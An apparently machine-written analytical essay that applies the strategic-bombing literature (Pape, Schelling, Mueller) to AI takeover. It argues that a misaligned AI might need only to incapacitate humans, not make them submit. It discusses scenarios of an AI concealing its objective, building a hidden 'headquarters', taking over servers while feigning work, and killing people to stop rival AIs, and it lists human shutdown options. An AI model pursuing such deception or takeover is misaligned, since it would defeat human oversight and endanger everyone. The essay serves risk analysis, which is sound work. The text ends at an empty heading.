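# Whether AI takeover needs submission or only the incapacitation of resistance

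## How does making people submit differ from making them unable to resist?

Strategic bombing targets an enemy's cities, factories, railways and power stations rather than its troops at the front. In the Second World War, the British air force concentrated on German civilians and the American air force on targets of military value, and both hoped to spare their side a long land campaign. In *Bombing to Win*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1996) compared thirty-three strategic air campaigns of the twentieth century and concluded that hurting civilians rarely makes their government give in.

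A separate literature deals with the danger that AI systems might escape human control. In the sense relevant here, an AI system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world" (*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, 2026). The fear is that a system smarter than people, with an objective they would reject, would have reason to hide that objective until it could act without human interference. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales describes the feared outcome as AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humans. More exactly, whether or not humans survive, takeover means that AI systems gain control over the future and humans cannot reverse it. Some experts call a loss of control implausible and others treat it as a real risk, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by ASIS International,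 an association of security professionals.

### The argument from bombing

The history of bombing suggests an argument for optimism about AI. It is a reconstruction from the air-power literature rather than a quotation from anyone:

1. Bombing has rarely made societies submit, even when the attacker was much the stronger side.
2. To take over, an AI would have to overpower human societies, and by similar means.
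3. So takeover would be hard, even for an AI with a great deal of destructive power.

There is a lot of evidence for Premise 1. Pape argues that conventional explosives do little damage compared with what a modern nation will tolerate, that people are deeply attached to their territory and their state, and that a long war tends to make them less willing to settle. Italy could not coerce Ethiopia in 1936, and the Allies could not bomb Germany into surrender, though both populations suffered terribly. In *Coercion Theory*, the historian Tami Davis Biddle cites a review of five studies in which attempts to make an opponent change course, through military or other threats, worked only about 35 per cent of the time. An AI seeking takeover would also demand more than most of these attackers did. Pape argues that governments are especially unlikely to surrender their homeland, and that societies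 that expect genocide do not surrender at all. If an AI needed humanity's surrender, this record would be a good reason to worry a little less about takeover.

Premise 2 is shakier. Pape limits the finding to conventional weapons and thinks that no state could hold out against nuclear punishment, so "similar means" is already a large assumption. The means might not resemble bombing at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how an attacker could seize an AI-controlled military through a backdoor or by cyber-warfare, though the attackers it has in mind are people. But suppose the AI had nothing heavier than ordinary bombs. The premise would still have a problem, because of the word "overpower". The objection goes like this:

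1. The finding about bombing concerns submission, which is a decision by people who could still resist to do what an attacker wants.
2. Takeover may need only incapacitation, which means leaving people unable to interfere effectively, whatever they decide.
3. So the rarity of submission does not, by itself, show that takeover would be hard.

The idea of takeover does not require getting a society to give in, and the optimist's conclusion follows only if it does. A system that hides its objective until humans can no longer interfere does not need their agreement.

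The objection does not show that takeover would be easy, since incapacitating a society may well be harder than frightening its government into a deal. Karl Mueller, in *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, a primer for military strategists, observes that states usually seek an enemy's capitulation rather than its complete incapacitation, because it takes less effort to end a war before the enemy has lost all ability to fight. But showing that takeover is hard would require evidence about how hard it is to destroy people's capacity to act, which a count of how often governments surrendered does not provide.

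### Brute force and coercion

The objection relies on a distinction between brute force and coercion that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force takes or prevents something directly, whatever the opponent decides. Coercion changes the opponent's decision by changing what the opponent stands to gain or lose by resisting. Schelling described this as the difference between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you".

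Coercion can fail in many more ways than brute force. The coercer has to know what the opponent treasures and fears. The opponent has to understand the demand, believe the threat, and believe that complying will bring relief, since someone who expects to die either way has no reason to comply. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed, because there has to be some outcome that both prefer to the threatened harm. Brute force depends on the enemy's strength but not on the enemy's wishes, which is why, as Schelling remarks, it works against weeds and floods as well as against armies. It also achieves nothing until it is used, whereas a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. According to Biddle, coercion is difficult mainly because the target decides the outcome.

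The same instrument can be used to make people submit or to make them unable to resist, but success is measured differently in each case. A state that jails criminals simply to keep them from committing crimes measures success by how many it has behind bars, while a state that uses jail as a threat measures it by how few it has to put there. Similarly, if a government fights on from the ruins of its cities, the bombing has failed to coerce it but may still have weakened it.

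An observer cannot tell brute force from coercion by looking at the violence. In Schelling's examples, hunting down the Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the dead and the burnt homes might have looked much the same. At Verdun in 1916, the German army killed French soldiers in enormous numbers. This was brute force if the purpose was to remove the French infantry as a military obstacle, and coercion if it was to make the loss of sons and husbands so unbearable that France would welcome surrender. Those in charge do not always decide which they intend. Schelling notes that it was never quite clear whether the blockades of the two world wars were supposed to make war unendurable for civilians or to starve the armies of supplies, and that people defended strategic bombing on both grounds too.

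The same attack can coerce people at one level of decision-making and only weaken those at another. In 1940 Churchill worried that Londoners might panic under the early German raids. For a Londoner deciding whether to go to work, the bombs were a threat of pain. For the government, which a few casualties were not going to sway, they caused inefficiency by disrupting transport and keeping people from their jobs. Similarly, gunfire on a battlefield coerces the soldiers who lay down their arms but not their high command, which just has fewer soldiers.

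An attacker can disable an organisation by getting its members to submit one at a time, so an AI that aimed only at incapacitation might still depend on many individual decisions to give in. Coercion could therefore be difficult at that level too, though probably less so. Most of Pape's reasons for thinking that coercion is hard concern nations with territory at stake, and a soldier under fire is much less able to hold out than a cabinet.

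American military doctrine makes a distinction similar to Schelling's, though Biddle considers the match imperfect. The armed forces' basic doctrinal publication distinguishes "annihilation", which makes an enemy helpless by physically destroying its military capabilities, from "erosion", which wears down the political will of its leaders or its society. Biddle also reports that an unpublished new version used "compellence", Schelling's term for coercion that makes an opponent do something, to mean brute force, which reverses its meaning. Terms in this field easily shift in meaning, and "denial" is the most likely to cause confusion here.

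### Why denial is still coercion

Pape divides coercion into two kinds. Coercion by punishment works by raising the suffering or cost of resisting. The attacker may bomb homes or cut off food, or may kill soldiers in such numbers that the public cannot stand it. Coercion by denial works by persuading the opponent that its military strategy will fail, so that it concedes rather than go on paying for nothing. Both act on a calculation that Pape writes as a simple formula:

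R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

R is the value of continuing to resist. B is what the government would gain or keep by resisting, and p(B) is the probability that it succeeds. C is the cost of resisting, and p(C) is the probability of having to bear that cost. A government concedes when R falls below zero. Pape treats B as roughly fixed, since an attacker can't persuade a nation that its territory is unimportant. Punishment raises C, denial lowers p(B), and what Pape calls a risk strategy, a slowly escalating campaign, raises p(C).

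Suppose a government values a province at 100, gives itself an even chance of keeping it, and is certain to suffer harm it rates at 30 if it fights. Then R is 50 − 30 = 20, so it fights. To make it give in, an attacker can use punishment to raise the harm above 50 or, with the harm still at 30, use denial to lower the government's estimate of its chances below 30 per cent.

Either way, the war ends because people who could have gone on fighting weighed their prospects and chose to stop. Incapacitation does not work through the formula, because once a government has lost the means to resist, the value of R no longer affects what happens. This matters most where surrender looks terrible. Pape allows that a government may fight on in a hopeless position if surrendering would be as bad for it as resisting. Denial fails against such a government because it refuses to surrender even when it sees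 that it will lose, but brute force does not require its agreement.

Mueller draws the same distinction with a spectrum that runs from pure destruction to pure punishment, with denial in between. Denial influences the enemy's beliefs about the future, leaving it to choose between surrendering now and surrendering later. Destruction does not depend on the enemy's will. Mueller's example is Israel's 1981 air attack on Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Israel wrecked the reactor to cripple Iraq's weapons programme temporarily, and presumably did not expect the Iraqi government to lose interest in nuclear weapons as a result.

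Before Pape, the political scientist Glenn Snyder used the word "denial" in a 1959 monograph to describe a form of deterrence, the branch of coercion that aims to stop an opponent from starting something. Aihito Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that Snyder's deterrence by denial rests on the ability to keep an enemy from taking territory, while deterrence by punishment rests on the threat of nuclear retaliation. Pape borrowed both concepts and widened them, so that denial also covers halting an attack already under way or making a state give up land it holds.

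Snyder also distinguished deterrence from defence, and this distinction is closer to the one between submission and incapacitation. In the passage Yamashita quotes, deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. The same army can do both, by discouraging invaders and by stopping those who come anyway. Incapacitation resembles defence in that it acts on what an opponent can do.

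Summing up the objection to the optimist's argument as a move "from coercion to denial" would therefore be misleading, because in Pape's vocabulary denial is a kind of coercion. In everyday English, whereas, to deny someone the use of a bridge is to block it, and Schelling lists denying access among the things force can do directly. Pape finds that when conventional coercion works, it works by denial. A reader who took "denial" to mean incapacitation would count those successes as cases of disabled societies, when they are cases of governments that changed their minds. Pape counts a war that ends only in total defeat as a failure of coercion.

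Making people submit and making them unable to resist are often hard to separate in practice. Mueller points out that the best way to convince an enemy that defeat is inevitable is usually to make it inevitable. A denial campaign and a campaign of destruction will therefore tend to hit the same targets. How much damage denial requires depends on what the enemy is trying to do. In 1972 North Vietnam was trying to conquer the South with a massive conventional offensive, and a fairly modest loss of military capability could be enough to spoil that plan. In 1991 Iraq hoped only to hold Kuwait by inflicting thousands of casualties on the attacking ground forces. Pape writes that defeating such an unambitious strategy requires almost as much damage as complete military victory. Cases like Iraq's can therefore provide some evidence about incapacitation, if one looks at the physical damage and not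 just at whether the government conceded.

### A working definition of incapacitation

Pape's description of brute force offers a usable standard for incapacitation. One side first routs the opposing army and then imposes demands on a government that "no longer controls organized forces capable of significantly impeding the victor's operations". Pape's example is Germany in early May 1945, when some combat units were still in the field but the government could no longer organize any concerted resistance to the occupation. Japan, Pape's contrasting case, is a model of submission because it surrendered that August before the Allies had fought the war to a finish, which spared many thousands of lives on both sides.

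By this standard, incapacitation requires far less than killing everyone. The remaining German soldiers had weapons and could presumably have gone on shooting, but nobody could organise them into a defence any more. Whether people are incapacitated also depends on what the victor is trying to do, because a population might be unable to stop one project but well able to stop another.

Pape and Schelling disagree about whether bargaining after a military victory counts as coercion. Schelling says it does, and regards the victory as often no more than a precondition for the bargaining. Pape thinks this is too broad, because a victor who can do unlimited harm with little loss to itself nearly always gets its way, and such easy successes reveal little about opponents who can still fight. In an AI takeover, defeating people and making demands of them would also be separate steps. An AI might need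 only to defeat people if it wanted nothing from them afterwards that required their collaboration.

The German example also differs from AI takeover in two ways. Pape had governments and armies in mind, whereas an AI would have to deal with anyone able to interfere, including people who are not in an army or under a government's orders. And Germany had to remain helpless only until Allied troops had occupied it. Takeover is control that humans cannot reverse, so they would have to remain incapacitated permanently, or at least until they could no longer undo the AI's control.

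## What does the record of strategic bombing measure?

The finding that bombing seldom makes societies submit comes from counting outcomes, so its implications for AI depend on which attacks Pape counted and how he scored them. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), Pape describes the goal in every case as explaining whether military pressure caused the target to accept the attacker's political demands. Because this concerns the target's decision, a country that repels its attacker and a country that is overrun can be scored the same way if neither accepted the demands.

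### Two kinds of attack that are not coercion

Pape defines coercion very broadly. It occurs whenever a state must choose between making concessions and suffering the consequences of refusing, which covers nearly every attempt to force a change in the status quo, including virtually all wars. But Pape names two main exceptions:

1. A fait accompli changes the status quo so quickly that the opponent has no opportunity to resist.
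2. In a war of extermination, the attacker would not accept any concession.

The target has no choice in either case that a theory of coercion could explain. Pape similarly argues that a military strategy that works only by surprise has no coercive value, because the attacker cannot use it to threaten anyone with defeat.

Several takeover scenarios that people worry about belong in these two classes. A system that hides its objective until humans can no longer interfere is preparing a fait accompli, and it would have good reason not to threaten anyone beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes human attackers seizing an AI-controlled military through a backdoor. If an AI did this too fast for anyone to take the weapons back, that would also be a fait accompli. Takeover also includes outcomes in which no humans survive, and an AI that wanted such an outcome would have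 no concession to ask for.

Other scenarios do involve coercion. If an AI threatened to destroy cities unless governments stopped trying to shut it down, Pape's findings would apply fairly directly. A takeover could also happen gradually, as people hand over control because it is convenient. Neither exception covers this case, but it isn't coercion either, since nobody makes a threat.

None of this shows that faits accomplis or wars of extermination are easy. The bombing record does not measure how often either succeeds. A fait accompli has to be fast and thorough, and Pape does not count how many attackers have tried one or how many succeeded. In a war of extermination, the attacker has to defeat everyone who can still fight, because societies that expect genocide do not surrender.

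### Which campaigns Pape counted

Pape chose to study strategic air power because it allows the cleanest comparison between punishment and denial. Naval coercion fails so often that there would be few successes to explain. Modern armies can rarely hurt civilians until they have broken through the front, so land campaigns offer very few cases of punishment to compare with denial, whereas bombers can be used for either. Pape then used three rules to decide which air campaigns to include in the sample.

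Pape includes only cases in which the attacker demanded something important, because a target might agree to a small demand under little or no pressure. He leaves out cases like the one in Aden in 1934, when British aircraft bombed Quteibi tribesmen to make their leaders pay a fine of five hundred dollars and hand over some men who had raided a caravan.

The attacker could not already have a monopoly of force, which rules out police actions inside a state and concessions after a war.

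Finally, the target had to understand that it was being threatened. Pape does not count President Truman's move of B-29 bombers to Britain during the Berlin crisis, because there is no evidence that Soviet leaders took it as a threat to attack. He does count the Soviet nuclear threat against Britain and France during the 1956 Suez crisis, because the British and French understood it as a threat. An AI that concealed its preparations would not meet this condition.

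Thirty-three campaigns satisfy these rules, from the German air raids on Britain in 1917 to the Gulf War of 1991. The book also divides these campaigns into forty cases, the number Pape uses in his 2022 article, by splitting a campaign where conditions changed so much that the target faced a different decision. Japan, for example, appears as a failure of coercion in 1944–45 and as a success in August 1945, while Germany appears as one failure for 1942–44 and another for 1945. Coercion succeeded in fourteen of the thirty-three campaigns and in sixteen of the forty cases.

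### How Pape scored them

Pape defines coercion as successful when the target concedes while it can still put up organised military resistance, whatever the attacker intended. By this definition, the Allies successfully coerced Italy in 1943. They did not expect it to surrender unconditionally before they had decisively defeated it, but it surrendered when they held only a tiny part of the mainland.

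Coercion fails if the attacker stops before the target concedes, or if the attacks continue and the target does not comply. It also fails if the war ends only with the target's complete defeat, because coercion is meant to get what one wants without fighting all the way to victory. Pape therefore counts a surrender long before defeat as an outstanding success and a surrender on the brink of defeat as a minor one.

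The appendix applies this rule to Germany in 1945. Pape rates Germany's civilian and military vulnerability as very high. Large parts of the population were certain to die if the fighting went on, and after January the remaining German forces could not hold any line for long or wear down the advancing armies. But the Germans refused to surrender and the Allies won on the battlefield, so the outcome counts as a failure. Venable and Lukasik (2021), historians who teach at the US Air Force's Air Command and Staff College, read the rule the same way in *'Bombing to Win' at 25*. They point out that the bombing counts as a failure even though it made the ground armies' fight significantly easier.

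In the last ten months of the war, American forces in the Atlantic theatre alone suffered 583,000 dead and wounded, and an earlier German surrender would have spared many of them. The bombing's "failure" was real in that sense, but it did not leave Germany in control of its own future.

Ethiopia and Spain are similar cases to Germany. Pape's table lists Italy's attempt to coerce Ethiopia in 1936 as a failure, although the war ended with Italy annexing Ethiopia. The Spanish Republic also counts as a failure of coercion, because the Nationalists had to defeat it completely. The three wars account for five of the twenty-four failures. A count of how often societies under air attack lost control of their future would have to include all three as losses.

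Pape explains Germany's refusal by adding a term to the formula for the value of resistance:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C) + C(s) × p(C(s))

C(s) is the harm that surrender itself would bring, apart from the loss of whatever the war is about, and p(C(s)) is the probability of suffering it. Suppose a government has no hope of winning, so B × p(B) is zero, and fighting on is certain to bring harm it rates at 30. Without the new term, R is −30 and the government should concede. If it also believes that surrender would certainly bring harm it rates at 50, R is 20 and it keeps fighting. By March 1945 Nazi and military leaders could see that they had lost, but they fought on to give refugees and soldiers time to flee from the Soviet advance to areas the Western Allies would occupy. The extra term therefore helps explain why the war lasted as long as it did, but by then no value of R could have saved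 the German state.

### Conceding and being disabled

Conceding and losing the capacity to resist are separate outcomes, so a society can be in any of four combinations. The table below uses Pape's standard for brute force to assess capacity. By that standard, Germany had lost its capacity to resist by early May 1945.

| | Capacity to resist remained | Capacity to resist destroyed |
|---|---|---|
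| **Conceded** | Italy 1943 | Empty, because Pape does not count demands imposed after complete defeat |
| **Did not concede** | Britain 1940; North Vietnam 1965–68 | Germany 1945 |

Italy surrendered before the Allies had decisively defeated its forces or occupied the country. Air raids had killed about 3,700 people since the previous October, few by the standards of that war. The Italian leaders' belief that they could no longer stop an invasion seems to have mattered more. The chief of staff told Mussolini in July that the Allies could land on the peninsula at will unless the Axis shifted its main effort to the Mediterranean, and Germany refused requests for more help.

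Britain was in a very different position in 1940 because the German air force never won control of the air over southern England, which Germany needed before it could invade. German bombs killed more than 44,000 people in 1940 and 1941. North Vietnam withstood American bombing from 1965 to 1968 partly because the guerrilla war it supported needed so few supplies that attacks on supply lines made little difference. The bombing killed an estimated 52,000 civilians out of a population of 18 million.

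Pape scores Britain, North Vietnam and Germany identically, which makes sense for studying coercion, but they should not count the same in the argument about AI. Attackers could neither persuade nor disable Britain or North Vietnam, so those two cases give the optimist some support. Germany's enemies disabled it without persuading it, though they needed enormous land armies as well as bombers to do so.

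The cell is empty because of Pape's definitions, not because of a finding about war. He excludes bargaining with the already defeated because success there is trivial. It would not help him choose between theories, because the target would give in whichever method the attacker used. It also would not show that coercion saves the attacker anything, because the victor has already fought the whole war.

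The boundary is a little blurred in practice. When Warsaw surrendered in September 1939, the Polish government had fled and organised resistance had almost ended in most of the country. Pape still counts the surrender as successful coercion because 120,000 Polish troops in the city laid down their arms.

Excluding the defeated is reasonable for studying how to influence an opponent who has a choice. But it removes the cases in which an attacker disabled its opponent first and made demands afterwards, and Pape thinks those demands nearly always succeed. His success rate therefore covers only targets that could still fight, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if an AI disabled people first and then wanted something from them.

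### What went with success

Pape rated each target's vulnerability on two scales. Civilian vulnerability is high if at least 1 per cent of the population may die despite the best countermeasures, and very high if at least 5 per cent are at risk. Military vulnerability is high if the target's leaders cannot be sure of taking or holding the disputed territory even with extra effort, and very high if they are almost certain they will lose it.

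Coercion succeeded in fourteen of the seventeen cases where military vulnerability was high or very high. Where it was medium or low, coercion succeeded in only two of twenty-three cases, both involving nuclear threats, and failed in all twenty-one conventional cases. Civilian vulnerability made much less difference. The success rate was 50 per cent where civilian vulnerability was high or very high and 33 per cent where it was lower. Without the four nuclear cases, the rate was 33 per cent in both groups.

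Sixteen successes in forty cases suggest that "bombing has rarely made societies submit" is too sweeping. The evidence better supports the claim that hurting civilians with conventional weapons rarely makes a government submit when it still thinks it can win. The successes are also limited evidence of what bombing can achieve, because in many cases the attacker used other instruments too. And the successes that Pape examined closely, against Japan, China, North Vietnam and Iraq, came so late that they saved the United States a final round of fighting at most.

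*When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter, 2001), a later statistical study of all instances of coercion through air power from 1917 to 1999, supports the main pattern. Success was more likely when the target's military vulnerability was higher, but civilian vulnerability and the target's type of regime had no effect. Success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. An AI that demanded permanent control would be asking for much more than that, so this is further evidence that people would refuse. Like Pape, though, Horowitz and Reiter studied whether coercion works, so they give no success rate for disabling people who refuse.

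Military vulnerability measures what leaders expect to happen to a particular objective, not whether their country is incapacitated. Pape rates Britain and France as highly vulnerable in 1938, when their own armed forces were intact, because they could not save Czechoslovakia from a German attack. He gives the Soviet Union the highest vulnerability rating in 1962 because it could not have defended its missiles in Cuba. None of the three governments was close to helpless. The correlation shows that governments tend to decide to give up an objective once they expect to lose it.

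John Warden, a retired US Air Force colonel who favoured attacks on enemy leaders, criticised the book's focus on territory in 1997, soon after it came out. Venable and Lukasik report his objection that many conflicts are about more than control of land. The objection has some force for AI takeover, where there might be no disputed territory to hold or concede.

### Why attackers bomb in the first place

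The sample is not a random selection of conflicts between the strong and the weak. Governments often turn to bombing because conquest would cost too much. Pape notes that leaders see coercion as a quick and cheap solution to otherwise hard and expensive problems, and that Presidents Johnson and Nixon supported strategic bombing in Vietnam as a cheap alternative to a long ground campaign. He sets aside the question of when states choose coercion over ordinary war.

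This could make attackers look weaker than they are. Suppose there are a hundred disputes. In forty, the attacker can easily overrun its opponent, so it invades and wins. In the other sixty, conquest would be too difficult, so the attacker bombs, and the opponent gives in twenty-four times. Someone who studied only the bombing would conclude that attackers get their way 40 per cent of the time, but they got their way in sixty-four of the hundred disputes, mostly by brute force. Pape's sample is less tidy than this invented example, because it includes campaigns such as the German attack on the Netherlands in 1940, in which bombing accompanied an invasion. But a count of bombing campaigns still tends to miss attackers who had no need to bomb.

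Some attackers in the sample also held back. The United States limited its 1986 attack on Libya to a single raid because neither the American public nor its European allies would have supported a longer campaign. An AI would not need voters' support. But Pape does not think restraint explains much. In his five detailed case studies, political limits and bad weather infrequently kept bombers from reaching the military objectives that the airmen thought they needed, and the campaigns usually failed despite doing the planned damage.

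Other selection effects help the optimist. States seldom attempt coercion unless they are militarily stronger than the target, and a sustained bombing campaign normally requires control of the air, so most of the failures happened to attackers with substantial advantages. Pape also claims that there are almost no cases where coercion would probably have worked but nobody tried it. If he is right, the record is missing few easy surrenders. His claim does not help estimate how many easy conquests are missing, because it covers only surrenders.

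Because these effects point in different directions, the success rate in Pape's sample should not be treated as the probability that an AI would succeed. An AI's choice of attack method would depend on the resources it would use and the risks it would face, which need not resemble those of a government that wants to avoid a ground war.

### What Pape claims about capacity

An optimist could reasonably reply that even if the outcomes in the table are about submission, Pape's explanation of them is partly about capacity. Pape argues that bombing fails to coerce both because people are stubborn and because their societies are hard to break. If societies are hard to break, that is evidence about takeover whether or not the AI wants anyone to surrender. His claims about capacity therefore need to be separated from his claims about stubbornness.

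Many of them are about will. Pape points to people's attachment to territory, the hardening effect of a long war, and leaders who hold out longer than their societies would like because they may lose power if they concede. He also argues that bombed civilians don't turn on their governments. In surveys of Germans after the Second World War, 62 per cent of people from unbombed towns said they had trusted their leaders, compared with 48 per cent from heavily bombed ones. Pape considers that difference far from decisive. Light bombing mostly made people angry at the attacker, and heavy bombing made them apathetic about politics. These findings help explain why governments don't give in, but an attacker that doesn't need a surrender could ignore most of them.

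The same observation can sometimes be evidence about either will or capacity. Bombing knocked out roughly nine-tenths of the electricity generation of North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq, but it did not cause a popular uprising in any of them. Pape offers this as evidence that punishment does not work. An attacker who wanted only to disable a country would not care about the lack of an uprising, but might care a great deal about the loss of electricity.

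Other claims are about capacity. Pape writes that the modern nation-state "is not a delicate mechanism" that an attacker can easily push to the point of collapse. He argues that shortages weaken an economy gradually, with no sudden breaking point, as people save scarce goods, put them to more important uses and find substitutes. Britain depended more on imported food in the two world wars than in the Napoleonic wars, but coped better with the shortages because its ability to compensate had grown faster than its dependence. In the First World War, Germany lost all access to imported nitrates, which it needed for explosives, but developed synthetic ones in time to avoid serious disruption.

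Pape also thinks attackers lack the information to prevent such adjustments. Their knowledge of the target's economy is always incomplete, and they often base their plans on how it worked in peacetime, so they never anticipate every way the defenders will work around the damage.

Conventional weapons have also killed a fairly small share of the people they were aimed at. The bombing of Japan, which Pape calls the most devastating campaign ever waged against civilians, killed 900,000 of the country's 70 million people, or about 1.3 per cent. In 1945 about 8 per cent of Japanese industrial workers were absent from work. Armies can recover from losses that look fatal. The Soviet army began the war with 3.5 million men and lost over 3 million during 1941, but it had substantially rebuilt by the following summer.

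Some of the evidence on capacity favours the attacker. An economy without a general breaking point may still have a few inputs that it can't do without. Japan imported nearly all of its oil, rubber, aluminium and tin, and its war economy collapsed once it had lost its merchant fleet and used up its stockpiles. Pape allows for such cases, since he thinks that cutting off imports can cripple a war economy when the materials are indispensable and neither substitutes nor savings can make up for them.

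Pape's best-known claim, that denial works better than punishment, is about both will and capacity. Changing leaders' minds may take much less damage than making them helpless, as North Vietnam's concession in 1972 illustrates.

The claims about capacity also depend on damage building up slowly. Pape explains that conventional bombing and blockade give a society time to evacuate its cities, reorganise its production and find substitutes, whereas nuclear weapons can devastate most of a population at once. An all-out nuclear attack might leave no government able to end the war. In a 1996 footnote, he added that chemical and biological weapons might have nearly the same capability already or soon.

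## What would an AI need from people?

Whether an AI would need anyone's submission depends on what it wants people to do. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling writes that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". An attacker can use force alone to keep people out, drive them away or kill them, but almost anything else requires the victims to do something themselves. In Schelling's example of an arrest, an unarmed fighter can disable a man with a few blows, but getting him to jail takes a "come-along" hold, which hurts until the man walks there himself. Schelling applied similar reasoning to the Cold War. The United States could certainly destroy a large part of Russia, but he thought it could conquer the country and use its economy only by threatening disaster until the Russians complied.

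An AI seeking takeover would want people not to interfere, and it could use destruction to make them unable to. It might also need them to work, for instance to keep power stations running or make computer chips, and destruction can't make them do that.

### How people could stop an AI

AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need a constant supply of electricity. People who wanted to stop an AI would have several options:

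1. They could cut off its electricity or switch off its servers.
2. They could attack the data centres, or the networks that connect them.
3. They could take back any money, property, robots or weapons that it had acquired.
4. They could build a rival AI, or use existing AIs against it.

An AI that had spread to servers around the world would be harder to stop. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three emergency measures against such an AI: a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a wide area; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. In principle, one country could take such measures quickly, without anyone else's agreement. Even if an AI had persuaded most governments to surrender, the others could therefore still act against it.

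Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, that AIs could overcome human opposition if they worked together. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. By Schelling's rule, force is enough to kill or contain people, but enslaving them takes submission, because slaves have to work.

Karnofsky's argument does not require AIs that are much cleverer than people. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ computer operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power that trained the system could then run it for:

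10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, so their numbers might grow quickly. In this scenario the AIs have plenty of copies to do mental work but lack bodies for physical work.

The AIs would also be vulnerable at first. Karnofsky accepts that if their hostility became obvious, humans could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. He expects the AIs to behave well until they have a "headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and build military equipment. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might take over a company's servers while appearing to still do the company's work. In time the headquarters might have enough destructive power that people would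 hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. The AIs would then be relying on deterrence, which depends on a human decision, and not on incapacitation.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that a rogue AI would get so far. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, from his newsletter Understanding AI, reviews Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lee points out that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which would not want to give up their power. Intelligence does not easily make up for this. The physicists of the Manhattan Project helped win a war but never took power from Roosevelt or Truman, because only the government could mobilise the resources to turn their ideas into a bomb. Lee also expects rival companies to match the leading AI within months, so people could defend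 themselves with other AIs, or with copies of the same one that had different goals.

Karnofsky considers a similar objection about a balance of power and answers that it fails if the AIs coordinate against humans. For the sake of argument, he assumes they would, whereas Lee assumes many would stay on the human side. If Lee is right, an AI attempting a takeover would have to disable those AIs as well as the people they were helping.

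### People as a source of rival AIs

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another. On their own they might stand no chance against the first, but the next one could be a real problem for it. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than making all of its infrastructure safe against whatever people built next. He also thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them, since people would keep trying to subvert the monitoring.

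The reasoning resembles the Mongol war creed that Schelling describes in his discussion of Genghis Khan. The Mongols believed that the defeated could never be friends of the victors, who would be safe only once the defeated were dead. If Soares is right, surrender would be of little use to an AI. A government might promise not to build a rival, but the promise would not bind its successor or a laboratory in another country. The AI would then have to incapacitate chip factories and AI researchers as well as armies.

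The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on Soares's post. He accepted that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, but argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humans. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent AI police to each person, which would use little energy compared with the person's own body.

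Soares and Christiano disagree about whether a powerful AI would need to kill people, but neither thinks it would need their consent. A person under perfect guard can refuse to submit indefinitely without being able to stop the AI. But the guards in this scenario are robots that a self-maintaining AI economy produces using almost none of its resources. An AI without such an economy would have to get its guards, and the electricity to run them, from somewhere else.

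### An AI population that needs no human labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed a milestone for when AIs stop needing human labour. In a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting infrastructure that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

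AIs would need much more than intelligence to keep running without people. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips, and replace whatever wore out. At first, the AIs might make more copies of themselves by using their existing chips more efficiently. Later they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. They would also need new materials as the old sources ran out, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

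The robots would also have to be in place already. Suppose an AI could run a power station, but people had never let it and still did the construction and maintenance themselves. If those people all died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects only a short gap between AIs becoming able to do the work and actually doing it, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own operations.

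Cotra thinks AIs would have to be self-sufficient before carrying out the most extreme form of takeover, killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, likewise treat the ability to carry on without people as a requirement for an AI to cause human extinction. But Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world, and keep robust control of it, while still depending on humans for important physical tasks, so some people would have to keep working.

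In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages by which any industry might come to depend less on people. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce something, however little, with no humans involved. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow it down more than removing the humans would, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed it up. Farming has not reached even adequacy. Tractors and harvesters raise yields enormously, but without human labor, output would fall to zero.

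Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, and thinks research is much closer to adequacy. Recent figures from AI companies support her view. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its AI model Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the new code in its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. These figures do not show what would happen if all the researchers left, which is what adequacy measures. They also concern computer work, whereas a power station needs people on site.

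### How soon, and with how many workers?

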